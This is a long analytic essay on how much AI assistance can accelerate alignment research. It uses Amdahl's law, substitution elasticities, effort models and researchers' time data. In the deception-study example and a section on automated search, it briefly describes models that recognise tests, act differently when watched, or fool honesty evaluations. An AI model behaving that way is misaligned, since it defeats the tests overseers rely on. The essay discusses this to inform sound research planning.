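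Even a team that has enough hours on average can have long delays. Bartolucci and Vivo model a team whose tasks arrive at random and wait in a queue for human attention. Suppose a task arrives every 20 hours on average and takes exactly ten hours by hand. By their formula, it waits five hours on average before anyone starts on it. Now suppose that with AI each task needs two hours of review, but one in ten contains a hidden error that takes another 50 hours to repair. The average human time per task falls from ten hours to seven, but the average wait rises to about ten and a half hours because every long repair delays the tasks behind it.

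In their formula, waiting times also grow without limit as the team's workload approaches its capacity. A team could keep its queue short by starting fewer projects, but it would then complete fewer than the ceiling allows. The delay matters most when each project depends on the result of the previous one. In their model, reviewers also respond rationally to congestion by checking fewer AI drafts and spending less time on each.

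### When human work grows with output

The estimates so far assume that the human steps take 35 hours per study, however much work the agents do. This is optimistic if each additional experiment gives the researcher something else to specify, check or repair, a case that Liang models.

In the model, a task consists of E small decisions, such as which scenarios to include or how to score an ambiguous answer. A fraction ν (the Greek letter nu) of them are novel, meaning that the AI system cannot reliably predict what the person wants. Human effort, H, has four components. People have to specify what they want for the novel decisions, and they have to verify the output by inspecting at least some fixed fraction of it. They also have to correct errors. Liang assumes that the AI's work drifts randomly away from what the person intended, so people have to intervene at regular intervals, and a task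 that is twice as long needs twice as many interventions. The fourth component is decomposing the task into pieces that an agent can handle. If verification, correction and decomposition cost c_v, c_c and c_d per decision, then:

H = (ν + c_v + c_c + c_d) × E

Better AI makes the sum in brackets smaller, but a task that is twice as large still takes twice the human effort.

This linear growth follows from Liang's assumption that each of the four costs is proportional to the size of the task, and he calls the derivation "essentially bookkeeping". He finds another consequence of the model more interesting. Human effort either grows in proportion to the task or, if all four costs fall to zero, does not grow at all. He says this prediction is the one most likely to be wrong.

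The model rests on five assumptions. The first is that decisions are independent, although in practice one high-level instruction can settle many smaller questions. The second is that every decision is either novel or routine, although AI may guess a person's wishes correctly 70% of the time. Liang thinks that relaxing either assumption would mostly reduce the human effort needed per decision. The third is that people have to inspect output to verify it, and the fourth is that they know what they want before the work begins. People who only discover what they want by seeing partial results have to be involved even more. The fifth is that the AI system does not learn during the task.

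Liang also ran simulations with tasks of up to 5,000 decisions.

| Simulated case | Novel decisions (ν) | Human effort per decision (H/E) |
|---|---|---|
| Low novelty | 10% | 0.38 |
| Medium novelty | 30% | 0.84 |
| High novelty | 80% | 1.99 |
| More capable AI that corrects many of its own errors | 30% | 0.36 |

Liang acknowledges that the simulations illustrate the model but do not test it. The results follow from the inputs by simple arithmetic. In the high-novelty case, each decision takes 0.80 units of work to specify and 0.05 to verify. The AI makes 0.57 errors per decision, and each error takes 2 units to correct, so the total is 1.99 units per decision. The simulations leave out the work of decomposing the task.

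The ratio H/E is measured in units of the effort it takes to specify one novel decision. The simulation never sets how much effort it takes to make and carry out that decision by hand, so the ratio is not a speedup, and a value of 1.99 does not mean that AI doubles the work. If doing it by hand takes 5 units, the high-novelty case is a speedup of 2.5x in human effort and the capable-AI case a speedup of about 14x. If it takes 1 unit, the high-novelty case is a twofold slowdown and the capable-AI case a speedup of 2.8x. Liang sometimes overlooks this, for instance when he equates a fall in the ratio from 1.0 to 0.1 with a tenfold gain in productivity, which is true only if doing the work by hand takes exactly 1.0 units.

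A large speedup is still possible when human effort grows linearly with the task. In another of Liang's simulations, effort grows in proportion to the task, but human effort per decision falls from 1.05 to 0.06, more than a seventeenfold reduction, as AI goes from inferring none of the person's wishes to inferring 99% of them. The effort per decision therefore matters more for the speedup than the linear growth does.

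Automatic checking could invalidate the model. *Agentic Economies for Autonomous Scientific Discovery* (2026) argues that formal and theoretical fields may speed up first, because programs such as Lean can check proofs, which removes a critical bottleneck. Liang agrees that machine-checkable criteria could eliminate most of the work of verification, but people would still have to specify the novel decisions. Human effort stops growing only when the goal is also fully specified, and few goals are fully specified because people discover many of their requirements only when they see a solution that violates them. If the researcher asked her agents to reduce the rate of false statements as far as possible, they might return a model that answers everything vaguely, and she would have to add a requirement she had not thought of.

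Liang's model would also fail if the AI system learned during the task. If the fraction of novel decisions fell in inverse proportion to the number already made, a person would have to specify about nine decisions in a task of 5,000, compared with 1,500 if the fraction stayed at 30%. Liang considers this the most likely way for his model to fail, but in March he knew of no system that learned this way.

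Human verification does not always have to grow with output. The researcher could estimate how often the grading program makes mistakes by reading 200 randomly chosen answers, and the estimate would be about equally precise whether the study produced 5,000 answers or 50,000. But a random sample is much less likely to reveal a single bug that invalidates the whole study. Human review probably grows slowly with output where small errors average out, and faster where one error can invalidate the results.

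If review does grow in proportion to the number of experiments, it also limits the gain from larger projects. In the study with ten times as many experiments, ten hours of review for each original study's worth of experiments would add 100 hours. The researcher would then do 685 hours' worth of work in 200 hours, a speedup of 3.4x instead of 6.9x. Even with instantaneous agents and a study of unlimited size, her speedup could not exceed 6.5x.

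Coordination between people can reduce the gain further. Liang adds a team model in which every member has to keep up with the others, which takes longer when agents make everyone more productive. In his example, AI cuts the human effort per decision to a tenth. The best team size falls from 100 people to 18, but the shortest completion time falls only from 100 units to 55, a speedup of 1.8x. Most of the gain goes into needing fewer people. A team of 18 would finish about five times sooner with AI than without it. These inputs are also invented, but the example shows that cutting effort tenfold can cut time by much less.

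### Adding or multiplying human and AI work

*Additive versus Multiplicative model of AI-assisted research* (Gietelink Oldenziel, 2025) contrasts two simpler models of how human and AI work combine. In the additive model, solving alignment takes a certain amount of research, regardless of how it is split between people and AI. In the multiplicative model, people manage AI "grad students", and the value they get from them depends on how well they can direct and judge the work. People who understand the problem twice as well get twice as much value from the same AI systems.

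The two models lead to different advice about what to do now. If contributions add up, alignment research by people today matters little, because AI will later do far more of it. If they multiply, the understanding people build now will make all later AI work more productive. Gietelink Oldenziel suggests that understanding could be worth ten times as much by then, though the figure is only illustrative.

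Neither model has a ceiling if taken literally. The comparison below assumes that human input stays constant. In the additive model, it also assumes that people and AI contribute equally at the start, and in Amdahl's law, that more AI labour speeds up everything except the human steps.

| Increase in AI labour | Additive model | Multiplicative model | Amdahl's law with a human share of 35% |
|---|---|---|---|
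| 10x | 5.5x | 10x | 2.4x |
| 100x | 50.5x | 100x | 2.8x |

Gietelink Oldenziel calls people's capacity to oversee and judge AI research the key bottleneck, which makes his description of the multiplicative model closer to Amdahl's law than to a product. In a product, people's judgement would affect how much each AI system achieves, but people could supervise any number of systems equally well.

One reader's experience fits his description. Language models helped them only with questions they could almost answer themselves, because several convincing wrong answers usually came before a correct one and they had to recognise it. Another reader doubted that supervising AI the way one supervises graduate students would remain a bottleneck for long. They expected more from scalable oversight, meaning methods that help people supervise AI systems whose work they cannot easily check, because it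 would let people use more powerful models at the same risk. A reply pointed out that nobody can measure that risk scientifically, and that experts' estimates of the probability of doom run from 0.0001% to 99%. Still, a better oversight method could reduce the review work in every alignment project that uses AI, whereas a researcher who studies one problem more deeply mainly gets better at supervising work on that problem.

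## Whether better or more work can make up for slow human steps

The researcher may change her mix of work as experiments get faster. Her 100-hour deception study needs 35 hours of human steps, but she settled on that mix when an experiment took her days to code. If experiments come to take almost none of her time, she may do better to think less about each one and run more of them. Amdahl's law leaves out this change because it assumes a fixed mix, under which every later study of the same value would also need 35 hours of human steps.

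A commenter on Redwood Research's essay about Mythos Preview objected that a company splits its effort between two kinds of work to suit their current speeds. If one kind becomes much faster, the company may find that it never strictly needed so much of the other. The commenter accepted Amdahl's reasoning only for true bottlenecks, where each further unit of progress takes as much of the slow work as the last.

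### Larger projects

Gustafson's reply to Amdahl, that scientists use a faster machine to solve larger problems, was an early form of this objection. His formula starts from the time spent on the fast machine. If serial work takes up a fraction s′ of that time and N processors share the rest, then:

scaled speedup = s′ + (1 − s′) × N

When s′ is 35% and experiments run ten times faster, this gives the 6.9x speedup for the researcher's enlarged project, compared with 2.4x from Amdahl's formula.

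*Reevaluating Amdahl's Law and Gustafson's Law* traces such disagreements to the way each formula measures the serial share. Gustafson's formula uses the share of time on the parallel machine, while Amdahl's uses the share of time a single processor would take. In the paper's example, ten processors spend 60% of a run on serial work. Gustafson's formula gives a speedup of 4.6x, but putting the same 60% into Amdahl's formula gives 1.6x. If the parallel run takes one unit of time, a single processor would need 0.6 units for the serial work and 4 for the rest. The serial share for Amdahl's formula is therefore only 13%, which also gives a speedup of 4.6x.

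The same conversion works for the researcher. Her enlarged project would have taken 685 hours by hand, and the human steps account for 35 of them, or 5%. Amdahl's law allows a 6.9x speedup on such a project, but it does not settle whether a project with so little thought in it is worth as much as 6.9 ordinary studies.

Extra work may be worth much less than its amount suggests. *Speeding Up Parallel Processing*, a 1988 report, warned that doing more work is different from solving a larger problem, because in many scientific problems the work grows faster than the problem's size. If the work grows with the cube of the size, a thousand times the computation solves a problem only ten times as large.

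### The elasticity of substitution

Economists measure how well one input can stand in for another by the elasticity of substitution, σ (sigma). If one input becomes 1% cheaper relative to another, people who want the most value for their money use about σ% more of it relative to the other. Left and right shoes have an elasticity of zero, since people need one of each whatever the prices. Butter and margarine have a high elasticity.

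The usual way to put σ into a model is the constant-elasticity-of-substitution (CES) production function, which *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) traces to the economist Robert Solow in 1956. Let J be the amount of work done on the human steps and E the amount of everything else, each as a multiple of its level before AI. The value of the research, again as a multiple of its old level, is then:

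value = [(1 − h) × E^ρ + h × J^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here h is the human share, as before. Now suppose that AI makes everything except the human steps a times faster, and that researchers divide their hours to get the most value. The result is a serial labour acceleration of:

speedup = [(1 − h) × a^(σ−1) + h]^(1/(σ−1))

With σ = 0 this becomes 1/[(1 − h)/a + h], which is Amdahl's law without review overhead. When σ is below 1, the term containing a shrinks towards zero as AI gets faster, and the speedup approaches a ceiling of h^(−1/(1−σ)). At σ = 1 the formula becomes a^(1−h), which has no ceiling. The square-root rule for valuing the five-person team's week was the σ = 1 case with a human share of 50%.

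If σ is 0.5 and AI does its part ten times faster, the researcher should spend about 63 of every 100 hours on the human steps and 37 on the rest. She then does 1.8 times as much thinking and 5.7 times as much experimental work, and the value of her research rises 3.2 times. If σ is zero, extra experiments are useless without extra thought, so she has to increase both equally. She then spends 84 hours on the human steps and does 2.4 times as much of both.

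The table gives results for a human share of 35%. The last column assumes that the AI's part takes no time, but that people still spend ten hours reviewing it for every original study's worth of work.

| σ | Speedup if the rest goes 10x faster | If it goes 100x faster | Ceiling | Ceiling with ten hours of review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.4x | 2.8x | 2.9x | 2.2x |
| 0.5 | 3.2x | 5.8x | 8.2x | 2.7x |
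| 0.7 | 3.7x | 9.2x | about 33x | 3.0x |
| 1 | 4.5x | 20x | none | 3.4x |
| 2 | 6.9x | 65x | none | 4.6x |

The ceiling is very sensitive to σ. For the ceiling to reach 10x, σ must be at least about 0.54 if the human share of research is 35%, 0.70 if it is 50%, and only 0.30 if it is 20%. With a 35% share and a σ of 0.7, the ceiling is 33x, but even a tenfold speedup would require AI to do its part about 130 times faster.

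The bottom row has the same 6.9x as Gustafson's estimate. The formula gives a gain that large only if σ is 2, and the researcher would then do best to spend only 5% of her time on the human steps.

Review overhead affects the ceilings more than anything else in the table. If review grows in proportion to AI output, the rest of the work can never go more than 65/10, or 6.5, times faster in human time. This limits how much substitution can help, so raising σ from 0 to 1 lifts the ceiling only from 2.2x to 3.4x. Teams can reach the high ceilings only if they can use many more experiments without reading many more of them.

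The ceilings also assume that everyone can move freed hours into the human steps. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* considers a case where the scarce input, computing power, stays fixed. With a σ of about 0.7, Oberfield and Raval's estimate for labour and capital in US manufacturing, AI software progress could go at most six times faster. Alignment teams would be in a similar position if the engineers who used to write the code lacked the experience to choose problems or interpret results. With no additional human judgement and a human share of 35%, the ceiling at σ = 0.5 falls from 8.2x to 2.9x, and at σ = 0 there is no speedup.

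However, the human share may fall. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models AI research with a σ between 0 and 1, so that tasks depend on one another, but lets the share of tasks that only people can do shrink as AI improves. At σ = 0.5, halving the human share from 35% to 17.5% would quadruple the ceiling to about 33x. But if the share shrinks because AI has taken over the human steps, the gain comes from automated alignment research rather than human-directed assistance.

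### What Anthropic's code output implies about σ

No one seems to have directly measured σ between human judgement and AI-assisted work in alignment research. The closest evidence is about coding. Anthropic reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per person as in 2021–2024, and in a July 2026 note, Kwa asked how much faster this made a researcher overall.

He assumed that researchers had spent half their time coding before AI and that AI helped them only with coding. With σ = 1, the answer is the square root of 8, or about 2.8x. He then repeated the calculation for other values of σ, each time working out how much faster coding must have become, per hour, for people who divide their time sensibly to end up with eight times the code.

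| σ between coding and other work | Implied speedup of coding per hour | Implied share of time now spent coding | Researcher speedup |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | about 114x | 3.5% | 2.56x |
| 0.5 | 23x | 17% | 2.75x |
| 1 | 8x | 50% | 2.83x |
| 2 | 4.8x | 83% | 2.91x |
| 3 | 4.2x | 95% | 3.07x |

The researcher speedup hardly depends on how well code substitutes for other work, because two effects offset each other. If code is a poor substitute, people would have spent less time coding once it became faster. They could then have produced eight times the code only if AI had made coding enormously faster, which would have freed a lot of time for other work. If code is a good substitute, people would have spent more time coding, and a modest speedup per hour would explain the same output. Kwa points out that this stability is partly luck, because the two effects cancel almost exactly when output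 has risen by a factor of e², or about 7.4, which happens to be close to 8.

The same numbers are also evidence against a very low σ. If σ were zero, additional code would be useless to researchers unless they also did more of everything else. They could at most double their other work, by giving it all their time, so code output could at most double too. It rose eightfold, so σ must be above zero. A σ of 0.3 would mean that Anthropic's staff now spend 3.5% of their time coding, which Kwa finds implausibly low. He considers it reasonable to believe that coding has become less than 23 times faster and still takes more than 17% of their time, which would make σ at least 0.5.

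The argument fails if the new code isn't comparable to the old, and Kwa lists several ways this could happen. One is that AI may need more lines to do the same thing. In a METR trial, ten developers who worked both with and without AI wrote somewhere between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task with it. If AI needs 1.8 times as many lines, the eightfold rise shrinks to 4.4-fold. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than a factor of two, because AI was already writing most of the code in late 2025, when output per person was 2.5 times the old level, and output still rose to 8 times the old level in the second quarter of 2026.

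Researchers may also be producing code that barely helps, or coding because it has become fun. Kwa's formula accounts for people taking on less valuable work as coding takes less time, but not for people misjudging what is worth doing. AI may also help less with the code that matters most. In a version of the model where AI speeds up important code much less than routine code, the researcher speedup drops to between 2.3x and 2.7x, and adding the 1.8-fold wordiness lowers it to about 2x. Kwa's overall estimate is 2.5x. Anthropic itself calls the eightfold figure "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain".

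Some of Kwa's colleagues at METR disagree with him. Nate Rush finds a twofold speedup plausible but thinks Kwa has changed his mind too much because of one metric. Rush argues that if AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Anthropic has only about 2.5 times as much real code, "and then the argument falls apart". He is also less sure which employees the average covers.

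Rush's figure weakens the lower bound on σ even more than it lowers the speedup. With 2.5 times as much code, Kwa's formula gives a researcher speedup of about 1.6x at σ = 1, but a σ of only 0.2 also fits. At that value, coding would have become about seven times faster and would still take 17% of people's time, which neither of Kwa's limits excludes. The evidence against strong complementarity therefore depends on most of the additional code being useful.

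Even if the bound holds, it applies to code and all other work at a company that mostly builds more capable AI. That other work includes writing, meetings and looking after experiments as well as the human steps. More code may partly replace some of this other work without replacing the judgement that a result is misleading.

Time records would be better evidence than lines of code. Kwa suggests that Anthropic could refine his estimate by measuring how its staff divide their hours. If the division has hardly changed, σ is close to 1. An alignment team could do the same for the human steps. Suppose these steps originally took 35% of the team's time and AI now does the rest ten times faster. If the team divides its time well, it would now spend 84% on the human steps when σ is zero, 63% when σ is 0.5, and still 35% when σ is 1. The team would need to record hours spent reviewing AI output separately,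 because counting them as human steps would make σ look lower than it is.

### The dispute over *AI 2027*

The best-known argument about whether such bottlenecks matter took place in April 2025, in the comments under Steve Newman's essay *AI 2027 is a Bet Against Amdahl's Law*. It was about speedups far above tenfold in research on more capable AI, but its premises also apply to alignment research.

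Newman argued from three premises. The first was that AI research involves many different activities, including designing and running experiments, collecting and cleaning data, building evaluations, managing training runs and testing for safety. He expected the list to grow. The second was that AI would speed up some of these much less than others. The third was that progress depends on all of them, so speeding up some cannot make up for slowness in others. In the discussion he gave an example with 200 activities that each take at least 0.1% of the work. If AI is superb at 190 of them and no help with the other ten, those ten still take at least 1% of the original effort, so research can go at most 100 times faster. He concluded that the forecast's speedups, which reach the thousands, require AI to accelerate nearly every detail of the work.

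*Takeoff Forecast* (Kokotajlo and Lifland, 2025), a supplement to the *AI 2027* scenario, had already rejected the premise that progress depends on every activity. It imagined an AI that is superb at choosing experiments but worse than people at carrying them out. In their example, carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and gets no faster, so Amdahl's law would allow research to speed up by at most a factor of two. Kokotajlo and Lifland argued that choosing experiments N times as valuable multiplies progress by N, whatever happens to the rest of the process, so research could exceed that limit if the AI's choices were several times as valuable.

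They had some evidence that choice matters this much. They asked eight acquaintances who worked or had worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind how much faster a company would progress if all its researchers were as good as its best rather than its median. The median answer was 6.25 times, with a factor of 3.25 from better choice of experiments alone. The survey was small and informal, but its result is consistent with companies' willingness to pay their top researchers very large sums.

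Newman replied that the example treats progress as the product of two factors, while real AI research has many parts, some of them hard to work around. He also expected AI to learn to choose good experiments well after it learned to run them. Lifland disagreed, if "well after" meant a long delay.

The example doesn't fit human-directed assistance, because in it better choices make up for slow execution, whereas here AI improves the execution and people go on choosing as before. A company could still gain by having its best people make the choices, but it could have done so without AI.

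*AI 2027* includes a stage similar to human-directed assistance. Its "superhuman coder" writes code far faster than any engineer, while elite human scientists manage teams of agents that carry out their plans. Kokotajlo and Lifland guess that coding would go about 100 times faster at this stage but AI research only five times faster, partly because people would still have to discuss results and decide what to try next. They attribute most of the fivefold gain to better use of chips. The company can devote all its chips to its most important project for a while, run smaller experiments, and catch bugs before they ruin a run. More elaborate experiments, which test several variables at once or rule out more alternative explanations, are the only item on their list that would clearly make interpretation easier. They estimate that these experiments would contribute a factor of 1.1 to 1.5 to the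 speedup.

Greenblatt disputed a different premise, that some activities would stay slow. The scenario's later speedups come from a "superhuman AI researcher", which by definition does the whole job of the best human researcher, 30 times faster and in far more copies. It can therefore do any task that would otherwise hold up the research at least as well as a person. In Newman's example, AI that was only as good as people at the ten slow activities would still do them 30 times faster, raising the limit from 100x to 3,000x. Greenblatt thought any remaining limit had to come from computing power or some other constraint outside the AI's work.

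Newman accepted this. He had read "AI researcher" as the narrow job of a machine-learning specialist, and conceded that his point about Amdahl's law rested mainly on that misunderstanding. The remaining dispute was about how long it would take to build a system with such broad abilities. Greenblatt thought the scenario's speedups were too high.

His reply settles the matter for the scenario because the AI researcher is defined so that no task stays slow. In human-directed assistance, however, the human steps stay at human speed by definition, however capable the AI is, so Newman's premise that some activities stay slow is true. Anyone who expects a speedup above Amdahl's ceiling therefore has to show that the fast work can replace some of the slow work.

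Kokotajlo and Lifland describe a researcher with ten times better research taste as needing a tenth of the resources for experiments to make the same progress. If they are right, the reverse suggests that more experiments can make up for weaker taste. A researcher with median taste could then keep up with the best by running about three times as many experiments, provided she had the chips. Newman allowed something similar in the discussion, writing that many quick, mediocre attempts can replace one good attempt "if you have a good way of identifying the best output".

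### More experiments in place of judgement

Alignment research sometimes has a good way to identify the best output. In the April 2026 safety project mentioned earlier, Anthropic gave agents the problem of getting a weak model to supervise a stronger one. The score was the share of the gap closed between the weak supervisor's own performance and the strong model's performance when trained on correct answers. Two human researchers closed roughly 23% of the gap in about a week. The agents closed 97% in a total of 800 hours, using about $18,000 of computing power.

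The agents proposed hypotheses, tested them and shared what they found. They didn't need an expert's sense of which idea would work, because each attempt received a score and they could drop the ones that scored badly. People had already chosen the problem and written the scoring rules, and every experiment relied on those decisions. For this kind of project, σ is probably high and the review overhead low.

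The result didn't transfer cleanly to the larger models Anthropic uses in its products. More attempts at the original task could not have revealed this. Someone had to ask whether a good score on the small problem predicted success on the larger models, and then test it.

In the deception study, additional experiments do not replace judgement. Increasing the number of scenarios from 400 to 40,000 would reduce the standard error of the specially trained model's 12% rate of lying from about 1.6 percentage points to less than 0.2. But if the model has learned to recognise tests, including the new ones, the researcher only gets a more precise measurement of how it behaves when it knows it is being tested. Epoch AI notes that, in research generally, doing the same work twice adds almost nothing. More effort helps only if it can be divided into different useful tasks.

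Agents could vary the experiments instead of repeating them. They could write a hundred versions of the scenarios that differ in length, tone and setting, and the researcher might notice that the model lies more often when a scenario looks less like a test. She could discover the problem this way without having suspected it, so σ is above zero even here. But the agents have to include the right kind of variation, and she has to see what the pattern means. If every version shares some feature that shows the model it is being tested, all hundred results will agree but be misleading.

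Failures are usually easier to see in research on making AI more capable than in alignment research. Anthropic argues that most progress in capabilities research is incremental, because researchers scale something up, see what breaks, fix it and try again. A model that gets worse at mathematics will score lower on mathematics tests, but one that gets better at deceiving its testers may score higher for honesty, and an automatic search for high scores would keep it. Where this can happen, running more experiments without more judgement can make the research worse, which the CES formula doesn't allow for at any value of σ.

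Alignment research includes projects with and without a reliable score, and a company deciding whether to deploy a model may need results from both. Suppose AI makes projects with a reliable score 100 times faster and the others three times faster. Quick results could replace some of the slow ones if, for example, a better training method made an honesty test unnecessary. But if the company needs that test regardless, it will reach its decision only three times faster.

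## How much of alignment research resists acceleration

The deception study's human share of 35% is an invented number, and nobody seems to have measured the real one for alignment research. Small surveys, interviews and individual researchers' estimates suggest that human judgement takes perhaps a fifth to a third of the time when experiments are quick to run and easy to score, around half when they are slow and hard to read, and most of the time in theoretical work. By Amdahl's law, those shares would limit the speedup to 3–5x for the quick experiments, about 2x for the slow ones and less than 2x for theory. A limit of 10x requires a human share of 10% or less, and no available figure for a whole project is that low.

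### What is known about researchers' time

The human share refers to a project's time before AI, so old records are more useful than new ones. The only time-use data specific to alignment seem to come from a survey that opened in March 2022, when researchers were still experimenting with GPT-3. *Results from a survey on tool use and workflows in alignment* reports that the 22 respondents, as a group, spent most of their time reading, discussing ideas, writing and brainstorming. It quotes individuals but gives no averages.

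Individual respondents divide their time very differently. One spent 70 to 75% of their time on interpretability (the study of how models work internally) coding and debugging, while another spent 60% of their time thinking alone. If AI did all the coding and debugging instantly and helped with nothing else, the first would do interpretability work 3.3 to 4 times as fast. The second would work at most 1.7 times as fast, even if AI did everything except the thinking instantly.

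The categories are also hard to match to the human steps. One respondent who ran reinforcement-learning experiments reported 50% programming, 20% reading and 15% developing ideas. This person's ceiling is 2x if AI eliminates only the programming, but 6.7x if it eliminates everything except developing ideas. None of the quoted answers gives a figure for interpreting results, so the ceiling could be anywhere in between. "Writing" is ambiguous too, because someone who spent 45% of the time writing and editing blog posts explained that much of this was working things out along the way.

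The share of one person's work that resists acceleration can change from day to day. *What is it like doing AI safety work* describes the routine of Alex Turner, who does both theory and experiments. On an empirical day he spends about six hours coding, one reading and one to two in conversation. On a theory day he divides his time fairly evenly between reading, writing and thinking, so AI that only wrote code would barely help him.

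Machine-learning researchers more broadly describe a similar pattern. Owen (2024) interviewed eight of them for Epoch AI's *Automation of AI R&D*. Six emphasised that planning and forming hypotheses are extremely important, but their descriptions suggested that these steps take little dedicated time. All eight described engineering and debugging as time-consuming. One thought that an agent that could run well-defined experiments would do work that now fills 60% of their time, which implies a speedup of at most 2.5x. Another thought the same agent would save "hours or days in a multi-month project".

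The second researcher's reasons imply that a human share estimated from old time records may be too low. People who write the code for something new see every decision it involves and can remember those decisions when a result looks wrong. If an agent writes the code, they have to acquire that understanding some other way, so they may spend part of the time saved on coding interpreting results.

Older data from a neighbouring field have the same problem with categories. Munson, at Sandia National Laboratories, surveyed people who applied data-mining methods and found that building models took 14% of the time on a typical project. The other 86% covers both preparing the data, much of which AI can now do, and using the results.

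Newer sources are larger but do not fill the gap. METR (2026) asked the 349 technical workers in its survey how they divide their working time, but has not published the answers. They may be rough, since by far the most common sign of bad data was time shares that added up to at least 150%. OpenAI sorted its agents' output by type of research task, which shows what the agents do but not how people spend their hours. The Epoch AI task list it used gives no time shares either.

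A company that started recording hours now would also miss how its researchers divided their time before AI. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take a growing share of its researchers' effort. In the deception study, the human steps would take 84% of the time if timing began after AI arrived, compared with 35% before. To recover the original share, a company would have to reconstruct old projects or pay researchers to work without AI, and METR notes that paying them to do so becomes more expensive as AI improves.

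### A forecast cut in half after two months

*I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI* contains the most detailed account of how the share can change. It comes from an interpretability researcher whose team works on parameter decomposition, which tries to split a network's parameters into simpler parts. The researcher used to think that AI could make safety research two or three times faster, and that a tenfold speedup would require AI so capable that it might well seize power, because the bottleneck was good ideas and weaker AI did not have them. The researcher then looked more closely at how the team spent its time.

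The team spent most of that time repeating the same cycle. They trained toy models (very small networks built for study) with many combinations of settings, then looked at the resulting metrics and figures and tried to guess what was going wrong. Then they tried more settings or changed the training method, and started again. They could not cover every combination because they were testing more than 20 possible loss functions (the quantities that training tries to minimise) along with other changes. A very wide search at the start would have taken too long to run and produced more output than they could make sense of.

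The researcher imagined many agents, each repeating this loop a few times without help. People would review a selection of the results and suggestions and tell the agents where to look next. The researcher expected most of the gain to come from letting agents run a search, read the metrics and run another search. The models of the time could not yet propose good changes to the training method, but a list of mediocre ones might help a strong researcher see the underlying problem.

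The researcher expected 6 to 12 months of tool improvements, without better models, to make this work three to five times as fast as it had been a year earlier. Reaching 10x seemed to need only somewhat more capable models. The researcher thought the team's work was more conceptual than most safety research, so they expected the average gain across the field to be larger.

Two months later the estimate for the same agenda was 1.5x to 2x. The team had moved from toy models to real ones. Searches that used to take less than an hour now took more than three, and the metrics were less clear. Much more of the work was thinking hard about which variants were worth trying. The researcher stood by 3x to 5x for the earlier phase and attributed the mistake to generalising from the previous 6 to 12 months. AI still seemed more useful than it had a year before, though by less than the first forecast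 suggested.

By Amdahl's law, a 3x to 5x speedup on toy models means that at most 20 to 33% of the work resisted acceleration. For real models, the limit is 50 to 67%. Some of that share is time spent waiting for longer runs, so the human share may have grown by less than these figures suggest.

Interpretability projects often move from toy models to real ones, because a finding about toy models matters mainly if it also holds for real ones. Applying a speedup measured in the early months to the whole project is then too optimistic. If a project originally spent half its time in each phase, and AI assistance makes the first phase 4 times as fast and the second 1.75 times as fast, the whole project goes only about 2.4 times as fast.

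The toy-model phase also fits the definition of human-directed assistance only loosely, because an agent that reads the metrics and chooses the next search is interpreting results and making small decisions about what to study. So little human time remained in the first forecast partly because the agents had taken over some of the judgement.

One reader agreed that researchers spend a great deal of time on menial work but doubted that this work was easy to automate. The reader had already shortened the wait for experimental results, and expected better infrastructure and smarter search methods to help more than agents would. If that is right, some of the predicted speedup is available without AI.

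### Three ways to divide alignment research

Nobody has measured the human share of alignment research, so researchers have tried to classify the work by how well it suits AI. Three recent classifications agree on which work suits AI best and least, but disagree about the work in between.

Carlsmith divides research by how people evaluate it. "Number go up" research has a clear metric, such as how often a model cheats on its coding tests. In what he calls normal science, experiments provide most of the evidence, but people still have to judge whether an experiment was well conducted and how its result fits with others. People can evaluate conceptual research, such as a strategy for a danger that nobody can yet test, only by thinking and arguing about it.

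He believes that much of alignment research is normal science. People have a good record of evaluating such work in physics and biology, so he is fairly optimistic about automating it. He is more worried about conceptual research, where experts often disagree indefinitely, as they do in philosophy. Conceptual research also contains many of the fuzzy tasks that *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* considers unsafe to delegate.

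This classification suggests how the human steps grow with output, although it was not designed to estimate time. When there is a good metric, people make most of their judgements once, when they choose it, and can then use it for any number of experiments. In normal science, people have to give some thought to every surprising result. Conceptual research is almost entirely thinking, although it doesn't have to wait for experiments.

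Work can also become easier to test. Carlsmith points out that more capable models let researchers run experiments on questions about deceptive models that had previously been theoretical. This could reduce the human share of the work on such questions, whereas the share that resisted acceleration rose in the parameter-decomposition project.

Africa sorts tasks by how soon he expects AI to do them. His four categories, from March 2026, are:

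- A: carrying out technical work to a clear specification, such as running a known test on a new model.
- B: open-ended technical work within a field, such as finding a proof strategy or working out what a component inside a model represents.
- C: formalisation, such as defining deceptive alignment precisely enough to be sure that a test measures it.
- D: conceptual and strategic judgement, such as deciding what the field should work on.

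He expected AI to do nearly all of category A within 6 to 12 months, but did not expect formalisation to change dramatically within 18 months. He calls the quantitative evidence on formalisation "thin" and asks readers to point him to good benchmarks, so his estimate of a twofold improvement there is little more than an informed guess.

If it is correct, the effect on the deception study is modest. Suppose choosing the problem and defining deception, which took ten hours, count entirely as formalisation and now take five. The 15 hours of interpretation and ten hours of evaluation stay the same. The human steps then take 30 hours instead of 35, and the ceiling on the speedup rises from 2.9x to 3.3x.

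Africa also argues that formalisation, rather than execution, holds back most of his team's research agendas. In three of the five, the team explicitly states that it has not found the right precise questions. Time records could still show little time spent on formalisation, because a team without a good question may spend months coding experiments that turn out not to matter. Its records would show a low human share, even though faster coding would bring it no closer to an answer.

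Designing a metric is conceptual work under the three types Cotton-Barratt described in November 2026, and he thinks AI will probably automate it along with the rest of that type. He expects a lot of automated empirical research before automation of the other types catches up. People could make that research more valuable by better specifying what to measure. Direct alignment work, such as auditing a model's training data or monitoring the model during training, could also use a lot of AI labour.

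The deception study shows how the three classifications overlap.

| Part of the study | Carlsmith | Africa | Cotton-Barratt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defining deception | Conceptual, unless experiments can test the definition | C | Conceptual |
| Coding and running the test | Normal science | A | Empirical |
| Explaining the fall from 30 lies to 12 | Normal science | B | Mostly empirical |
| Deciding whether to change how models are trained | Largely conceptual | D | Conceptual |

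In all three, the definition and the final decision are among the hardest parts to automate. The main uncertainty is the explanation of the result, which is also the longest human step in this example. Someone who follows Cotton-Barratt will report a lower human share for empirical research than someone who counts the metric as part of the experiment, even if both describe the same work.

An October 2026 report in Epoch AI's *AI adoption and use* tested frontier models on tasks from Epoch AI's own research. It found the models reliable when the task was well defined, but they still failed at the more open-ended aspects.

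### Scores for ten research areas

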